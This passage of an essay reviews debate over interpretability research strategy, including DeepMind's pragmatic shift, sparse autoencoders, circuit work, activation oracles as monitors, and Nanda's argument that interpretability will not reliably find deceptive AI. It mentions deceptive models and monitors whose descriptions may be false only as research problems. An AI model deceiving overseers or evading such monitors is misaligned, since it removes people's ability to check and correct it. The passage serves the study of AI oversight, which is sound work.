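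The team also widened the definition of its job. The work once had to both look at a model's internals and try to understand the model, but now either is enough. A misuse probe counts even if nobody learns how the model works, and so does reading Gemini's reasoning, even though nobody looked inside the model. The team admits that this isn't mechanistic interpretability as people usually mean it, and says the name doesn't matter. That is true for a team choosing projects, but the name matters a lot in the dispute with Segerie, because he had recommended reading a model's reasoning as an alternative to interpretability. If it now counts as interpretability, the field can claim the successes of an approach he predicted would beat it.

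Hendrycks thanked Nanda in the comments for explaining the change openly, since most people change direction quietly. He also said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable and blamed what he called a "genius worship culture" around Olah. He had left interpretability out of a list of open safety problems he published with colleagues in 2021, which gives his claim of foresight some weight. But SAEs worked better than even Segerie expected, so the path to this outcome was less predictable than Hendrycks implies.

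### Has the field given up too early?

Ngo disliked the new approach for the same reason he had disliked Segerie's post. He wrote that theories of change and ten-year deadlines steer people away from important discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. He worried that a generation of safety researchers had settled for small reductions in risk and no longer tried to understand intelligence. After Shah pushed back, Ngo clarified that his wider complaint was mainly about other parts of the field, which he considered less relevant to solving alignment than Nanda's work.

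One commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from small improvements, so people who think such improvements can prevent a catastrophe should usually prefer them. Another asked whether open-ended curiosity had led to dangerous AI in the first place. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, and that the field set this aside when it began to pursue better scores with larger models. If he is right, curiosity needs some protection from the pressure to improve easily measured results, but he doesn't say how a safety team would provide it.

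DeepMind's team concedes part of Ngo's argument, accepting that the most important discoveries may come from undirected work and that it may miss some of them because of its time limits. Its members disagree about how much undirected work to do. They want some of the field to continue with it, but expect researchers to do too much of it if left to themselves, because many of them enjoy it most. This argument applies to the next researcher to join the field, and it could stop being true if enough people follow the advice to do less undirected work.

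Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had worked on the company's sparse models, defended the older goal that same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He disputed reports that the ambitious programme had died, arguing that researchers had made steady progress towards simpler circuits that describe the model's behaviour more faithfully. He thought that really understanding a failure would better equip developers to fix its cause, whereas a cruder tool may only remove the symptom.

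Gao's measure of progress is better than an SAE's reconstruction error because a person can check a small circuit that still performs the task. But like reconstruction error, circuit size could keep improving for years without showing whether the method will ever work on a commercial model or what a safety team would do with the result. DeepMind's team says it would welcome any complicated method, including ambitious reverse engineering, that clearly succeeds on an important task. Gao's approach needs more time before such a test would be fair, and the two sides disagree mainly about how long to wait.

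*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to the new approach on different grounds, arguing that the field now judges work both by how well it explains a model and by how well it changes what the model does, and that the second standard is displacing the first. Interpretability researchers have to do extra work on activations, then compete with black-box methods that don't require it. Projects survive if they outperform those methods, whether or not anyone understands the model better, so a researcher who found a true explanation through a lot of work would lose to one who found a better prompt.

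Tools that describe activations in English, such as activation oracles, may do badly on both scores. They are closer to a trained interface than to an account of the mechanism, and they aren't much use as monitors if their descriptions are false. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* asks researchers to be honest about which score they are trying to improve, though it doesn't call pragmatic work useless.

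That request seems reasonable, and DeepMind's team could meet it without changing much, since it already allows tasks that test understanding by prediction. The stronger claim, that research aimed at usefulness will displace research aimed at understanding, depends on who funds and hires researchers. A company with a product to release may well stop paying for explanations that don't improve it. Universities have less reason to stop, and Potts notes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people who think analysis is overrated should still hope someone else is doing it.

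AI systems may also change how much human effort either kind of work takes. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda imagines AI in a data centre doing the equivalent of thousands of years of work by brilliant interpretability researchers, which he thinks is reasonably likely to happen before AI becomes superintelligent. These systems could, for instance, inspect every feature in an SAE in detail, which no human team would have time to do. Segerie's argument about scarce researchers would then be much weaker. People would instead have to decide how far to trust explanations written by the same kind of system they were trying to check.
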